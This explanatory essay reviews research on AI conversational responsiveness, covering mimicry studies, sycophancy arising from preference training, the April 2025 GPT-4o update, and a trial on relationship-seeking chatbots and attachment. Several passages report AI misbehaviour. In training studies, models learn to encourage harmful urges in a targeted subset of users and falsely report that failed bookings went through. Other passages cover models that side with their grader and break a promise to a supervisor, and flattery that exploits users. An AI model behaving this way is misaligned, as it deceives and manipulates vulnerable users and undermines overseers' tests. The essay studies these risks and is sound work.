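# Conversational responsiveness in AI: rapport, persuasion and manipulation

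## What is conversational responsiveness, and why would it help a manipulator?

Conversational responsiveness is a speaker's tendency to adapt what they say and how they say it to the person they are talking to. People do this without noticing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it too. They match a user's tone, go along with much of what the user believes, and keep responding for as long as the user keeps typing. Many users like this, but the same behavior could help a manipulator get a user's money, vote or secrets.

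Suppose a woman writes that her husband died in March and she still can't go into his workshop. The reply reads: "March was so recent. You told me the room still smells of sawdust, and I don't think you have to open that door before you want to. Is anyone helping you with the house and the money?"

A bereavement counsellor or a swindler could have written this reply. A counsellor would ask the closing question because paperwork overwhelms many widowed people and it helps to know who is around. A swindler would ask it to find out whether there is a son or an accountant who would notice a large transfer. We can't tell which of them wrote the reply without knowing what the writer wants or seeing what the writer asks for a few weeks later.

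Attentiveness may not help the swindler, since the lie about the investment may be all that persuades the victim. If attentiveness does help, it is still unclear whether a model could have the counsellor's manner without being useful to the swindler.

### The parts of an attentive reply

The reply to the widow repeats her word, March, and matches her plain sentences. This is called mirroring, which means copying a partner's words, style or tone, or their movements when two people are in the same room. Researchers who measure it in language call it linguistic convergence.

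The reply also takes her side. She feels that she can't go in yet, and the writer agrees that she needn't. Accommodation means adjusting one's style or stated views towards those of a partner. Adjusting one's views is the part that causes trouble, since the partner may be wrong. A model that agrees with, praises or validates users beyond what the facts support is sycophantic. In *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, a review of how being copied affects people, Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023) similarly distinguish copied movements from copied preferences and values. If someone says she likes jazz and her companion says that he does too, she may feel this as a kind of imitation. They think it is still unknown whether both kinds affect people through the same mental mechanisms.

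Responsiveness also includes a warm tone, which is different from agreement. A nurse can be gentle while telling a patient that he has to stop drinking.

Lastly, the writer has remembered the sawdust. Machines differ most from people in sustained attention and memory. A counsellor may have an hour a week for each client, and a swindler courting six victims has to keep notes. A model answers in the same even tone at three in the morning as at noon, and if the product stores past conversations, it can bring up the sawdust again months later.

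These components can occur in any combination. For example, a call-centre script is warm but has no memory, while a good editor remembers everything and agrees with little of it. People easily mistake an experiment on one component, usually mirroring, for evidence about the others.

### Feeling understood

Rapport is the sense, on one side or both, that a conversation is friendly, easy and mutually attentive. Psychologists have rarely measured it the same way, using questionnaires about involvement, togetherness, compatibility, or whether two people felt "in step". Perceived responsiveness is narrower. It is a person's feeling that a partner understands, values and cares about them.

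The idea goes back to the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, who described intimacy as a process in 1988. One person discloses something personal, and disclosing feelings matters more than disclosing facts. The partner responds, and the discloser interprets the response in light of their own hopes, fears and past relationships. As a result, the discloser feels more or less understood (the partner sees me accurately), validated (the partner respects what I feel) and cared for. If the feeling is good, the discloser tends to reveal more next time, and so closeness builds.

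On this account, the partner doesn't have to care, as long as the discloser reads the response as caring. The process also leads the discloser to reveal more, which gives a manipulator the information they need. The widow who feels understood about the workshop will probably say more about the son, the house and the savings without being asked.

People ordinarily have some protection against manipulation because listening closely takes time and effort. If someone listens for an hour and remembers the details a month later, that is fair evidence that they care, or at least that they want something badly enough to make the effort. When an AI can do the same for a fraction of a penny, its attentiveness isn't evidence of either, though people may take a while to stop interpreting it that way.

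### When fitting in goes wrong

In the 1970s the social psychologist Howard Giles and several colleagues began studying why people change how they talk depending on who is listening, and their work grew into communication accommodation theory. Its main terms are convergence, a shift towards the partner's way of speaking (accent, pace, pauses, vocabulary, how much one reveals), and divergence, a shift away or a deliberate refusal to shift, as when speakers thicken an accent to show which group they belong to. People converge to gain approval and to make themselves easier to understand. The person with less status usually converges more, as when a job applicant adapts to an interviewer.

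The theory is equally about the listener, who has to decide why the speaker is adapting. Giles described an experiment in Canada in which French-speaking listeners heard an English speaker switch to French. They responded more warmly when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they attributed the switch to the pressure of the situation. If listeners suspect a worse motive, the same behaviour can sound like mockery, as it does when a stranger takes on your accent. Speakers can also adapt too much. People who use baby talk with an old man, or shout at a blind one, are adapting to a stereotype, and they make him feel worse.

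People may also see convergence as calculated. If a salesman says he supports your football team and grew up near your mother, you may suspect that he is playing up common ground to make a sale. Convergence therefore helps a manipulator only while the target either doesn't notice it or assumes a decent motive. It is hard to say whether a chatbot would arouse more or less suspicion than a person. A user may suspect the motives of the company behind it, or may believe that a program has no motives and so see nothing to suspect.

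### Does copying people buy influence?

Most of the experimental evidence concerns physical mimicry, starting with Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh's work in 1999. They gave the name "chameleon effect" to people's tendency to copy the postures and mannerisms of those around them without meaning to. In one experiment, 72 students each spent 15 minutes describing photographs with an assistant of the experimenters who posed as another participant. The assistant mirrored the posture and movements of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the other 35. The mirrored students rated her 6.62 out of 9 for likability, compared with 5.91 from the others, and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly. Only one of the 37 noticed any similarity, and she didn't recognize it as mimicry.

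Wicher and colleagues call this the landmark study and describe later ones that used the method in commercial settings. In a cosmetics shop, for example, customers spent more when the person serving them copied their movements. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* reports, from field experiments in a hotel and a grocery shop, that the benefit extends from the employee who does the copying to the whole company.

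Mimicry may also help a manipulator even when people know that the manipulator has behaved badly. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports an experiment with about 650 people that combined mimicry with information about the mimic's past conduct. Mimicry raised liking from 3.66 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale. A record of immoral behaviour lowered liking, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced the effect of mimicry.

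*Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) replaced the human mimics of these earlier studies with an algorithm. In the experiment, 69 students in virtual-reality helmets listened to a digital agent, shown as a head and shoulders, speak for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half the students, the agent repeated their own head movements after a four-second delay. For the other half, it replayed the previous participant's movements, which were just as lifelike but unrelated to the listener's. The students whose movements were copied found the agent more persuasive and more likeable, although they knew it was a computer. The program did not need to understand the students, because it applied the same rule to every movement.

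Jarrett (2005) reports in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* that the experimenters excluded from the analysis eight students who noticed the copying. All eight must have come from the half whom the agent copied, so they made up nearly a quarter of that group, and they may well have been the ones who disliked it most. The result therefore applies only to mimicry that goes unnoticed, but a designer who used mimicry would also have to deal with the people who notice it.

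Even so, Bailenson and Yee warned that "algorithmic mimics may become commonplace" in chat rooms and games. Three years later, in *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) ran a Turing test limited to one dimension of movement, in which people had to tell another human from a computer. When the computer copied their movements, they did worse than chance, which means they tended to mistake the computer for the human.

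### The weaker and contrary results

Later work has found much less support for the effect. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016), participants took turns describing photographs with avatars, life-sized animated figures on a screen. Some avatars copied the participant's head and torso movements after one or three seconds, while others played back recorded movements. Among the 50 people in the first experiment, rapport was slightly higher with the avatars that copied them (0.69 against 0.63), but trust, felt similarity and smoothness didn't differ reliably.

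Hale and Hamilton then ran a second experiment with 40 people and four avatars, registering their design and analysis in advance. They found no reliable effect of copying on liking, rapport or trust. They also tested behaviour with a virtual maze in which the avatars gave advice about the route. Participants followed the advice about 63% of the time whether or not the avatar had copied them. They put more weight on the second experiment and think the first result may have been a false positive.

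How one copies another person's movements also matters. In *The Reverse Chameleon Effect*, Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues (2020) had 117 people talk for 10 to 15 minutes with a virtual man who wanted to learn about groceries such as ketchup and light bulbs. For some participants, he moved his head as a mirror image would, to the same side as theirs. For others, he copied them anatomically, turning to his own right when they turned to their right, which looks like the opposite direction to someone facing him. Anatomical copying made people rate him lower than no copying did. Mirror copying led to slightly higher ratings than no copying, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. It was marginally significant or significant in some analyses run afterwards.

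Casasanto and colleagues also offer an explanation for the strong results of older experiments. A confederate knows when she is supposed to mimic, and her expectations can affect how she behaves. People also copy each other all the time, so a confederate who holds back is behaving unusually, and her partner may find her cold. Part of the classic effect could therefore come from participants reacting badly to the confederate in the control group, rather than reacting well to being mimicked.

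In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (Rauchbauer, Jank and colleagues, 2023), the confederate moved in both conditions so that no participant had a stiff partner. With some of the 180 participants, all women, she copied each change of posture after three to five seconds. With the rest, she waited just as long and then moved a different part of her body. Participants' existing empathy explained closeness, donations to charity and willingness to help better than the mimicry did.

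Pooled analyses give more favourable results. One, covering 60 published and unpublished experiments, found that synchrony (moving at the same moment as a partner) produced a medium-sized gain in friendly attitudes and helpful behaviour. But synchrony differs from delayed copying, and pooling experiments can't fix a flaw they share. In a review of the mimicry literature, Hale and Hamilton (2016) call effects such as liking "fragile", which seems about right. Wicher and colleagues suspect that too little or too much mimicry works against the mimic, and that people dislike a mimic they have caught.

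Copying gestures therefore seems to give a manipulator only a small and unreliable advantage. There is less evidence about its effect on influence than on liking, and the two direct tests of copying by a machine had conflicting results. Bailenson and Yee's listeners found the mimic more persuasive, but Hale and Hamilton's participants were no more likely to take its advice. A text chatbot can't copy gestures, but it can copy wording and style. Tests of that belong with the evidence on attachment.

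One finding in Wicher and colleagues' review may apply to chatbots better than the rest. Some experiments suggest that people like someone more when that person responds promptly to their movements, even with a different movement. If so, what people enjoy is having an effect on someone, and copying is only one way to show it. A chatbot shows it in nearly every line by responding to what the user wrote.

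### Dual use

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as certain centrifuges or encryption equipment. Writers on AI have borrowed it for abilities that can both help and harm. Mimicry by machines already has a benign use. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization* reports on work with people with schizophrenia, many of whom find social contact hard. Participants moved their arms more when facing an agent that copied them, and reported more comfort on one of three questions, though they were no more eager to meet the agent again. Bailenson and Yee had used the same principle to promote a security policy.

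Dual use, the fact that a trait can serve both good and harmful ends, is a weak objection by itself. Good spelling also helps swindlers, but that isn't a reason to make models misspell. The objection is stronger when the trait substantially helps the harmful use and the harm can be limited without losing the benefit. Officials can check the buyer, quantity and destination of centrifuges, but there may be nothing comparable to check for responsiveness, since the good and bad uses can consist of the same sentences.

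People can misuse a model's responsiveness even if the model has no bad intentions. A criminal can use a general-purpose model's conversational manner to manipulate people, and a company can tune a companion app (a product whose main purpose is a continuing relationship with an AI character) to keep lonely customers paying.

### Four meanings of "separable"

People who argue about whether the two uses can come apart often have different things in mind.

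They may mean that the uses are conceptually distinct, so one can describe what the counsellor does without also describing what the swindler does. Warmth and agreement are easy to separate in this way, as the nurse with the drinking patient shows. Rapport and manipulation are harder to separate. Manipulation is roughly influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement instead of informing it, but philosophers dispute the exact wording, and the wording matters a good deal.

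They may mean that the two have different effects on people. But two things can be defined separately and still always occur together. If whatever makes the widow feel understood also makes her more willing to send money, separate definitions don't help a designer. If the result of Hale and Hamilton's first experiment had held up, it would have been a small example of rapport rising without a change in trust. Only experiments that measure comfort and compliance in the same people can settle this.

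An engineer is more likely to mean a difference inside the model. Training might have linked warmth and sycophancy so closely that weakening one also weakens the other, or it might have left them separate. Researchers can test this with a steering vector, a pattern they add to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a single trait, and then check whether related traits change too.

When a moderator, a parent or a bank says that the uses of responsiveness can be distinguished, they will mean that an observer of the conversation can tell them apart. The reply about the workshop was written so that an observer could not. Six weeks of messages might be enough to show the difference, if one correspondent keeps asking about the widow's friends and the other keeps suggesting that she not mention things to her son.

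A yes in one of these senses doesn't imply a yes in the others. Engineers could find that warmth and sycophancy are separate inside a model and remove the sycophancy, but a criminal could still use the model to defraud people of their savings, because he needs only the warmth. A victim's bank might detect the fraud from the transcript without knowing anything about the model.

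## Why do language models adapt to the people they talk to?

According to Giles, people converge because they want approval and to be understood. A language model could adapt to its users without wanting anything, because of its training. Developers first train it to predict text, then on people's judgements of its replies, and sometimes also on its users' reactions. Predicting text seems to produce most of the mirroring, while the later training has more to do with agreement and charm.

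### Learning to continue a conversation

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Most text is consistent in style. A letter that opens formally usually ends formally, and a joke on a forum tends to get a joke back. A model therefore predicts better if it picks up the style of the preceding text. In a chat, that text includes the user's messages, so the model tends to pick up the user's style.

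To measure the result, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave models the first five or more turns of an existing conversation and had them write one speaker's remaining lines. They compared each model's lines with the person's original lines at the same points, and used lines picked at random from the same collection to check for chance resemblance. The conversations came from three collections: everyday dialogues written by learners of English, film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR. The sixteen models came from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Eight had only been through pretraining, and the other eight were "instruction-tuned" versions of the same models, trained further to work as assistants.

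One measure compared the lengths of neighbouring turns, a and b, with the formula 1 − |a − b|/(a + b). Two turns of equal length score 1, and a ten-word reply to a thirty-word message scores 0.5. A second measure applied the same formula to function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, which people use with little thought. The other two measures were how many proper nouns the reply repeated and how many of its words were new.

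Sixteen models and three collections gave 48 comparisons on each measure. The models matched the previous line significantly better than chance in 39 comparisons on length, 41 on vocabulary, 44 on function words and all 48 on proper nouns. They also converged more than the original speaker did in 30 comparisons on length and 38 on vocabulary.

Some of the excess matching comes from how rarely a model uses certain words, rather than from mirroring. The largest pretrained Llama used fewer quantifiers (words like "some" and "many") than people did, whether or not the other speaker had just used one. Most lines contain no quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will match its partner most of the time without adapting.

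Instruction-tuned models generally matched their partner's style less than pretrained ones did, and some Gemma models matched function words less than people did. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated more than people did. Larger models also matched style slightly less, but the difference was not significant. On this evidence, a chatbot's style mirroring comes largely from pretraining, and instruction tuning mostly weakens it.

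Blevins and colleagues suspect that models converge because they learn from complete documents, often written by a single author in a consistent style. They didn't test this, but one of their results fits it. On most measures, the models' lines were more like the earlier lines of the speaker they replaced than like the other speaker's, as people's lines are. We would expect this pattern if a model predicts how a character will go on talking, but not if it simply copies its partner. However, the conversations were all fixed in advance, so no live user responded to the models' lines. Chatbots may mirror people more or less than this when asked for a recipe or a tax rule.

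Prediction could also explain some agreement, since a text that opens with a firm opinion usually goes on to defend it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier work in which sycophancy often grew during later training and tended to rise with model size. In Blevins and colleagues' data, however, convergence of style fell with later training, so agreement probably needs a separate explanation.

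### Learning what raters prefer

Preference training means adjusting a model towards the replies that people, or a model of people's choices, rate higher. In the usual version, the developer shows raters a prompt with two replies and asks which is better. Raters can't judge every reply the model will ever write, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score, r. The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices is

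P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two replies have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A reply with a higher score is more likely to win, and its chance approaches certainty as the gap between the scores grows. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every score would not change the chances.

Suppose the widow from the workshop tells a model that she has decided to sell the house this month. Reply A tells her to trust her instincts. Reply B suggests waiting until she has seen a year's bills. If the reward model scores A 0.4 higher than B, it predicts that raters will prefer A in 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%, of comparisons, which is only a mild preference for agreement.

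The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. Shapira and colleagues set out the ideal case, in which training multiplies each reply's original probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the multiplier is exp(r/0.1), A's extra 0.4 of reward makes its multiplier e^4, or about 55, times as large as B's. If A and B were equally likely before training, A ends up with a probability of about 98% and B with about 2%.

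The numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the 0.1. It sets how weak the penalty is, and so how strongly training changes the model. With 1 in its place, the replies would end at 60 to 40, the same as the raters' split. The result also depends on how often the model gave reply A before training. If it had done so only once in a thousand times, the same training would raise that to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where a model is already confident of its answer whatever the user believes. Their mathematics also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no real developer has.

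Raters do seem to prefer agreement, as the example assumes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, and that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater may find the agreeable reply kinder, or may share the user's mistake and so prefer the reply that repeats it.

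Raters can prefer the agreeable reply in most comparisons without tilting the reward towards agreement, because the formula averages log-odds, which give a lopsided vote far more weight than a narrow one. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where that reply is dangerous. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction on average. But very hard optimization can reverse this, because a few agreeable replies with exceptionally high scores may come to dominate.

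Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score sycophantic replies higher than corrections. They took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and produced 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

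Reward models favoured the truth more often than not, so preference training should make a model more willing to correct people on most of these questions. On a large minority, it makes the model less willing. Unlike these questions, the widow's decision about the house has no right answer, so there is less to offset a reward model's bias toward agreeable replies.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, since people with a mistaken belief will tend to give lower ratings to replies that correct it. They didn't test this, but chatbot users are in that position when they give a reply a thumbs-up.

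### Learning from users' approval

Companies get users' ratings for free and in large numbers. Training on these ratings can also teach a model to tailor manipulation to each user, because a user's message shows who is asking and the model can learn to give different people different replies. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so training on paid raters' judgements can teach it to exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common.

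Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this could go wrong. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, talk with users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model towards the approved replies and away from the others, then repeated the cycle. They did this in four settings: therapy-like talk, booking travel, advice on risky choices, and politics.

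Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users with an urge to go back to drugs or steal something rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do so. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed with an error that users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement to do harm. The model learned to identify that 2% from their background details and encouraged them to do harm, while treating everyone else properly. It did this even when the background didn't describe those users as gullible. After this training, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

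The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, they had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. The trained model stopped lying about completed bookings but began talking people out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

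The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how common such users are, and shows only that a model can learn through training to identify them if they exist. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to be informative. The model was small even by 2024 standards, but a more capable one should, if anything, be better at telling users apart.

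Meta has since trained models on the approval of real users. Users of its chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They chose the heart partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

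The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. The absolute increase was small, since only about one reply in a thousand got a heart to begin with. It was greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users are also most likely to confide in a chatbot. The tone of the heart-weighted version also became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

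The model also began saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said it repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The new model was cheerful but less attentive than the one it replaced. Training on approval reinforces whatever happens to accompany approval, which may or may not be responsiveness.

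Han and colleagues broke their results down by type of conversation, which wouldn't show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Their work confirms that approval from real users can change a model's manner and lead it to exploit the approval signal. It is not yet known whether such approval also leads a model to target vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

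### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training gone wrong involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

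OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which a model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable replies. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

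The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of those checks. Managers weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

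User trials were poor evidence of whether the model was sycophantic, because sycophancy raises the score when users are asked whether they like a model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, the company promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good.

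OpenAI wrote this explanation of its own mistake within days and called it an early assessment. Because it released the changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, the account fits what Shapira and colleagues' mathematics would predict. A modest preference for agreement did little harm while another reward opposed it, and became obvious to users within days once that other reward's influence weakened.

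### Siding with the grader

In all these cases, a model could learn to please people without any notion of being rated, simply because training strengthened whatever had pleased them before. More recent models sometimes do have that notion, and reason in writing about what the program that scores their work will reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded success at tasks and included no safety training. They then trained these copies further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One set of documents said that the automatic grader favoured one way of writing code and users favoured another, and a second set swapped these preferences. If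 a model's code matches the style the grader was said to favour in both cases, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

Averaged over fourteen sets of coding tasks, copies from late in the run did this more than early copies. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed little over the run. The team then tested a more serious matter than coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

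These results bear on conversation only indirectly, because the tasks involved writing code or acting as an agent. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to what they tested. They note that in ordinary chat a model might rely on a rough sense of what satisfies users, and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. A chatbot trained on people's preferences, they say, might instead be most alert to reward when it is talking to someone. The copies also had no safety training, unlike the o3 that the public used.

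The grader's preferences in the experiment also conflicted with the users', so a model that sided with the grader failed to accommodate the users. When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up ratings, however, the user is the grader. Seeking reward would then look like exceptional attentiveness, until what the user approves of differs from what is good for them. If the tendency does extend to chat, a model might also stop flattering users whenever it believes a tester will mark it down for doing so, and developers would learn less from their tests for sycophancy.

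### Friendlier models from 2023 to 2025

If short-term approval has shaped chatbots across the industry, newer ones should behave more like friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in relationship-seeking, their term for acting as a friend would, for example by joking, claiming feelings or experiences, confiding in the user, or showing investment in them. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and many smaller developers. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply from 1 to 10.

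Models scored 0.95 points higher for each later year of release (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). For comparison, the researchers used a steering vector to make a Llama model more or less relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model scored about the same as the Llama model when it was made more relationship-seeking at a little over a quarter of the strongest setting in their trial with users.

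A rise of nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale is large and unlikely to come from one company's practices. But each model gave only one reply to each prompt, and the prompts were written to bring out relationship-seeking, so the scores don't measure how often models do this in everyday use. Every score also depends on how GPT-4.1 rates friendliness.

We also can't tell from the trend alone what caused it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers have fitted their models too closely to preferences gathered in single conversations, when a friendly model appeals most. In their month-long trial, much of that early advantage wore off. Developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose. OpenAI said the April 2025 update was partly an attempt to improve GPT-4o's default personality, and a company that wants a warmer chatbot can write warm example replies and train it on them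 without consulting users.

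## Does responsiveness make people attached to an AI?

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before their trial and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Of these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to products designed for companionship.

Some chatbot users may be attached to the AI, meaning they feel distress at parting, rely on it, confide in it or want to return. But a survey can't show whether the chatbot's manner caused this, because people who long for company may also seek out the friendliest chatbots. Kirk and colleagues therefore randomly assigned people to models that acted more or less like a friend, and followed the participants for a month.

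### Controlling the dose

The researchers set each model's manner with a steering vector. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, researchers replace the activations h with

h + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. The later layers then work from the altered numbers. A positive λ strengthens the trait, a negative λ weakens it, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

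The difficulty is finding a v that corresponds to the trait. Kirk and colleagues had language models write about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. They then searched for a vector that made the following quantity large:

log(P′(friendly) / P(friendly)) − log(P′(distant) / P(distant)).

P is the probability that the ordinary model gives a reply, and P′ is the probability after adding the vector v. If adding v doubles the probability of the friendly reply and halves that of the distant one, the quantity is log 4, or about 1.4. The search also favoured vectors that had the opposite effect when subtracted. Preference training uses similar pairs of replies, but it adjusts the model itself, whereas this search changed only v.

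A written instruction can also make a model friendlier, but users can override it by asking the model to behave differently. In one test, simulated users did this halfway through a chat, for instance by telling the model to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even when steered more strongly than in the trial.

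The vector increased sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's sycophancy score on a standard test rose steadily with λ, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial only used values between −1 and 1, but people who talked to the friendlier models probably also heard more agreement, which may explain some of the effects.

### Four weeks of conversation

The trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) of a vector applied to Llama 3.1 70B. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to talk about personal matters, such as health or relationships, and half to debate British policy. Half had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half's model started afresh each day. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions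 a month later.

Most of the results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, in which the researchers deliberately made the model cold and formal. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot would probably show smaller differences.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking models and rose by about as much for the distant ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful. The average difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

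Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with statements about their model. Relationship-seeking raised perceived understanding (feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts) by 10.3 points. It raised separation distress by 6.0 points, and reliance and comfort with disclosure by between 2 and 3 points each. It also moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, although on average they still saw it more as a tool. At the end, people who had talked to the friendlier models were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

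Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5) and were lower at the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that claims a childhood or gushes with feeling may strike people as false. A company that wanted attached customers would therefore do better with moderate friendliness than with the maximum, and the median model of 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak.

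### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure someone gets from a thing, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever.

Kirk and colleagues think they saw a mild version of this. They measured liking with participants' daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting with the weekly statement about feeling sad that the conversations were over. They then fitted a trend line to each person's answers on each measure. Both lines rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more over time without wanting it more. The remaining 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a dependency profile.

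To express the effect of the model's manner, they borrowed a figure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, we would expect one more to show the dependency profile, an increase in risk of about 4 percentage points. The figure was also 23 for talking about personal matters instead of politics. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and personal conversations, we would expect one more case for every 11 people than among those who had neither, an increase of about 9 percentage points.

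"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. The profile depends on the direction of two trends, so the main analysis treats someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly the same as someone with a serious problem. The wanting trend rests on one survey question, asked four times. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose both access to the model and the pay that came with the study. Losing the pay may explain part of the overall rise, but not why sadness rose faster with friendlier models, because participants were paid the same whichever model they used.

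The researchers also tested attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, even though it took unpaid time. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had met the model only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one session or twenty. On average, friendly models didn't draw significantly more goodbyes than distant ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest models.

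Attachment might be harmless, or even welcome, if it benefited people. Relationship-seeking models did lift people's mood slightly just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. After four weeks, the models had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing. Perceived understanding, which one would expect to grow in a good friendship, fell from week to week with every model, and faster with the friendlier ones.

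### Which part does the work?

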